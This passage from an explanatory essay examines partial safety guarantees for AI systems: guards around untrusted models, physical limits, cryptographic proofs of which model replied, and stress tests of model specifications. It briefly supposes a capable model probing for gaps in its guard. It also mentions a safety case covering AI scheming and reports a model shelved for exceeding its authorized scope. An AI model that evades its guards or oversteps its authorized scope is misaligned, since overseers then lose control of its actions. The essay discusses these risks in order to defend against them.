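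The move to cybersecurity fits the claim that verified trust will stay narrow, because many security properties already have precise specifications. Faster AI progress is a good explanation for cancelling the machine-learning part but a weaker one for dropping the physical applications, because better AI should also make world models of grids and supply chains easier to build. ARIA's case for dropping those applications depends on urgency. Dalrymple argued that the programme had to make an impact sooner, that software gives faster feedback, and that AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous.

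ARIA has an interest in blaming the change on outside events rather than on failure. Still, ARIA doesn't mention in its explanations any physical specification that its researchers tried and failed to write. ARIA dropped the main physical demonstrations before they could test the objection about real-world safety, so the change is only weak evidence that verification must stay narrow.

Under its original plan, too, ARIA promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain and looked for the kind of well-understood, predictable problem that Ammann recommended in reply to critics. Dalrymple's argument for international cooperation only required guaranteed systems to deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. ARIA never planned to verify a general-purpose assistant, but it gave up its plan for persuading the world to put such systems behind gatekeepers.

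### Guards around an untrusted model

Other approaches do without a complete specification and offer something more limited:

| Approach | What it guarantees if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|
| Assured guard | The system's actions stay within limits that the guard can check |
| Physical bound | A physical quantity stays below a limit, whatever the software does |
| Proof of inference | A reply is what a particular model computes from a particular prompt |
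| Rules in ordinary language | Nothing, though they tell people what behaviour to expect |

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply traditional safety engineering to AI. They think nobody currently understands neural networks well enough to rule out dangerous faults, and they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They would treat the model as untrusted and add a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's actions and overrides unsafe ones.

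A good guard can make an unreliable model part of a reliable system. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 requests, and the guard misses one in a million of those actions. The rate of dangerous actions that get through is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

Bloomfield and Rushby say that fatal accidents in aircraft and cars must be about this rare. But the guard's failure rate has to apply to the dangerous actions that this model proposes. A capable model that looks for gaps in the guard could make the rate much higher than tests suggest. A proof that covers every possible action would still hold.

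Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no machine learning and engineers can verify it by conventional means. An AI-controlled aircraft can have such a guard if safety means staying inside a geofence, because ordinary navigation equipment can measure its position. Designers can also change the task to suit the guard, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track, where it doesn't need to recognize other traffic.

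On a public road, a car's guard may have to rely on machine learning to see. Suppose the guard brakes when the estimated distance to an obstacle is no more than the stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its braking rate. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 25 metres. If the perception system overestimates every distance by 20 metres, the guard brakes when a pedestrian is only five metres away. The car then hits the pedestrian at almost 18 metres per second, even though a proof that the guard follows its braking rule would still be valid.

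Simple emergency brakes avoid some of this complexity but cover few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at junctions. A driverless taxi can also do harm without a collision, for instance by getting in the way of emergency services.

A guard for a general-purpose assistant has the same problem as the judge function that Melo and colleagues described, because someone has to define what it should reject. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards need well-defined requirements. For general-purpose AI, they rely more on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They add that resilience doesn't directly suit systems whose failures would be irreversible.

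### Limits that don't depend on software

Young, who argues that every specification of harm is incomplete, proposes physical limits that hold whatever state the software is in. If q is a physical quantity such as speed or temperature, the guarantee has the form

for every software state s and time t, q(s, t) ≤ q_max

Take a 10-kilogram robot cart standing on a level floor, with no energy source except a power supply that delivers at most 50 watts. After t seconds, its energy of motion is at most 50t joules, so

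½ × 10 × v² ≤ 50t

If a mechanical timer cuts the power after one second, the cart can never go faster than about 3.2 metres per second, even if an attacker replaces all the software. The trusted base is the power supply, the timer and the level floor.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for a robot manufacturer whose AI agent writes product code. A mistake in the code could injure someone years later, so the company checks the code before adding it to the product and puts physical controls on the robots. The case covers ordinary mistakes as well as scheming by the AI system. It sets the threshold for unacceptable harm at $10 million, a hundredth of the figure assumed for the Google DeepMind case it adapts.

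Physical limits are less useful against harm done with words, since sending a dangerous instruction takes almost no energy. Engineers could disconnect an assistant from the network or restrict it to yes-or-no answers. But even 20 such answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, and an assistant with these restrictions would be of little use for open-ended work.

### Proving which model replied

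Someone who uses an AI model over the internet can't normally tell which model produced a reply. The provider may have switched to a cheaper one, or an attacker may have altered the text. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators from academia and industry released FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a cryptographic proof to a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes the software and its overhead.

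The provider first publishes a commitment c, which acts as a fingerprint of the model's weights w (the numbers that determine its behaviour). For a prompt x and a reply y, the proof shows that the provider knows weights w such that

Commit(w) = c and Model(w, x) = y

The proof doesn't reveal the weights. The user doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because the provider encodes a record of it so that an error anywhere changes most of the encoded version. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, notes that FlashProve uses Reed-Solomon codes for this. These codes treat a list of numbers as a polynomial and record its value at many points.

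Two different polynomials of degree below 1,000 can agree at no more than 999 points. If the provider records 4,000 points, a false polynomial differs from the true one at more than three-quarters of them. The chance that 40 random checks all miss the difference is below (1/4)⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. The real protocol is more complicated because the user doesn't have the true polynomial and has to check instead that the record follows the rules of the calculation.

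Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security, the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the units of text a model processes) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

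Proving a model's output has already become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, that would take about nine seconds. These are Anthropic's own measurements, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) also reports that over the past two years, research groups have been closing the gap between running a model and proving its output.

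FlashProve still can't handle most real conversations. Infobae notes that it covers at most 1,024 tokens and works only with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and chooses its words deterministically. Most services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's preferred choice at every position. The exact specification would therefore reject replies from an honest provider. FlashProve's looser setting accepts some differences but doesn't establish how the text was produced.

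Anthropic's researchers used Lean to prove security properties of the protocol. The fast program that checks the proofs has no such guarantee, although it agreed with a slower Lean version on every test. Users must also get the commitment from someone they trust, because if they accept it from the provider they are checking, they don't know which model it identifies.

FlashProve needs no description of good behaviour because the model serves as its own specification, much as an old program can serve as the specification for a faster one. A proof that the model wrote a recommendation is valid even if the model recommended a lethal dose of a drug. Accuracy and safety need separate evaluation, as Ticong points out.

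The proof is more useful when combined with tests. If evaluators have measured how often a model gives dangerous answers to certain kinds of prompt, a proof of inference can show that the service is still running the model they tested. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic also thinks such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

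### Rules in ordinary language

AI companies also publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe how their models should behave. These documents cover far more situations than any formal specification of an AI system. Companies use them to train and evaluate models, but the rules can conflict, and no proof checker can determine whether a model obeys them.

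In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts. From a list of 3,307 values, they generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a model to choose between two values. For example, a question about charging different prices in rich and poor regions may set business success against fairness. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

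Companies may disagree because they want different behaviour, not because any one company's rules are contradictory, so the researchers also compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own specification. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common among requests that produced strong disagreement as among the others. Some of these violations may reflect poor training rather than poor rules. But three AI judges, asked whether answers complied with the specification, agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests that the specification can be interpreted in different ways.

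The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so the results don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. They do show that a long list of reasonable principles can fail to determine an answer. When someone asks about a poison, for instance, a rule to assume good intentions may conflict with a rule against giving dangerous help. A solver can detect such a contradiction in a formal specification, as it did with Ryanair's refund rules, but a language model will usually just give an answer.

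Clearer rules would not guarantee obedience either. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026), OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

### Whether partial guarantees add up

Guarantees against different harms don't protect a system from the harms they leave out. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant could cause harm by setting a drug pump wrongly, by leaking records or by giving bad advice. The probability of any harm on a given request is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

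P(any harm) ≤ P(pump error) + P(leak) + P(bad advice) + P(anything else)

Suppose a guard limits pump errors to one in a billion, a verified barrier limits leaks to one in a million, and tests suggest bad advice once in 1,000 requests. The first three terms then add up to about 0.001001. Almost all of that comes from bad advice, so a better guard on the pump would make hardly any difference. The last term covers harms that nobody has thought of, and none of the guarantees limits it.

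Safeguards against the same harm work better together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous answers. If their errors are independent, both miss only one dangerous answer in 10,000. If the second checker misses half of the answers that the first one misses, one in 200 gets through. If they always miss the same answers, the second adds nothing. Two language models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, whereas a mechanical limit on a pump doesn't depend on how either model interprets a sentence.

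*The Open-Box Fallacy*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 conference, argues that regulators should authorize particular uses of a model rather than the model in general. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond the AI's abilities. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the tasks look similar.

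The paper proposes six requirements for each use, including independent checks, monitoring and a way to withdraw the system. Each requirement scores 1 if the use meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the use is authorized only if the lowest score is 1. A use that meets five of the six isn't authorized, even though its average score is 0.83. A strong proof about one component therefore can't make up for a complete lack of monitoring. The paper doesn't claim that meeting all six requirements makes a system safe.

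Partial guarantees can therefore justify considerable trust in a particular use if people can list the serious harms and limit what the system can do. They don't justify general trust in a model, because a new task may bring harms that none of them covers. Limiting what the system can do helps even with harms that nobody has specified. For example, letting the hospital's assistant advise a doctor but not order drugs itself gives the doctor a chance to reject bad advice.
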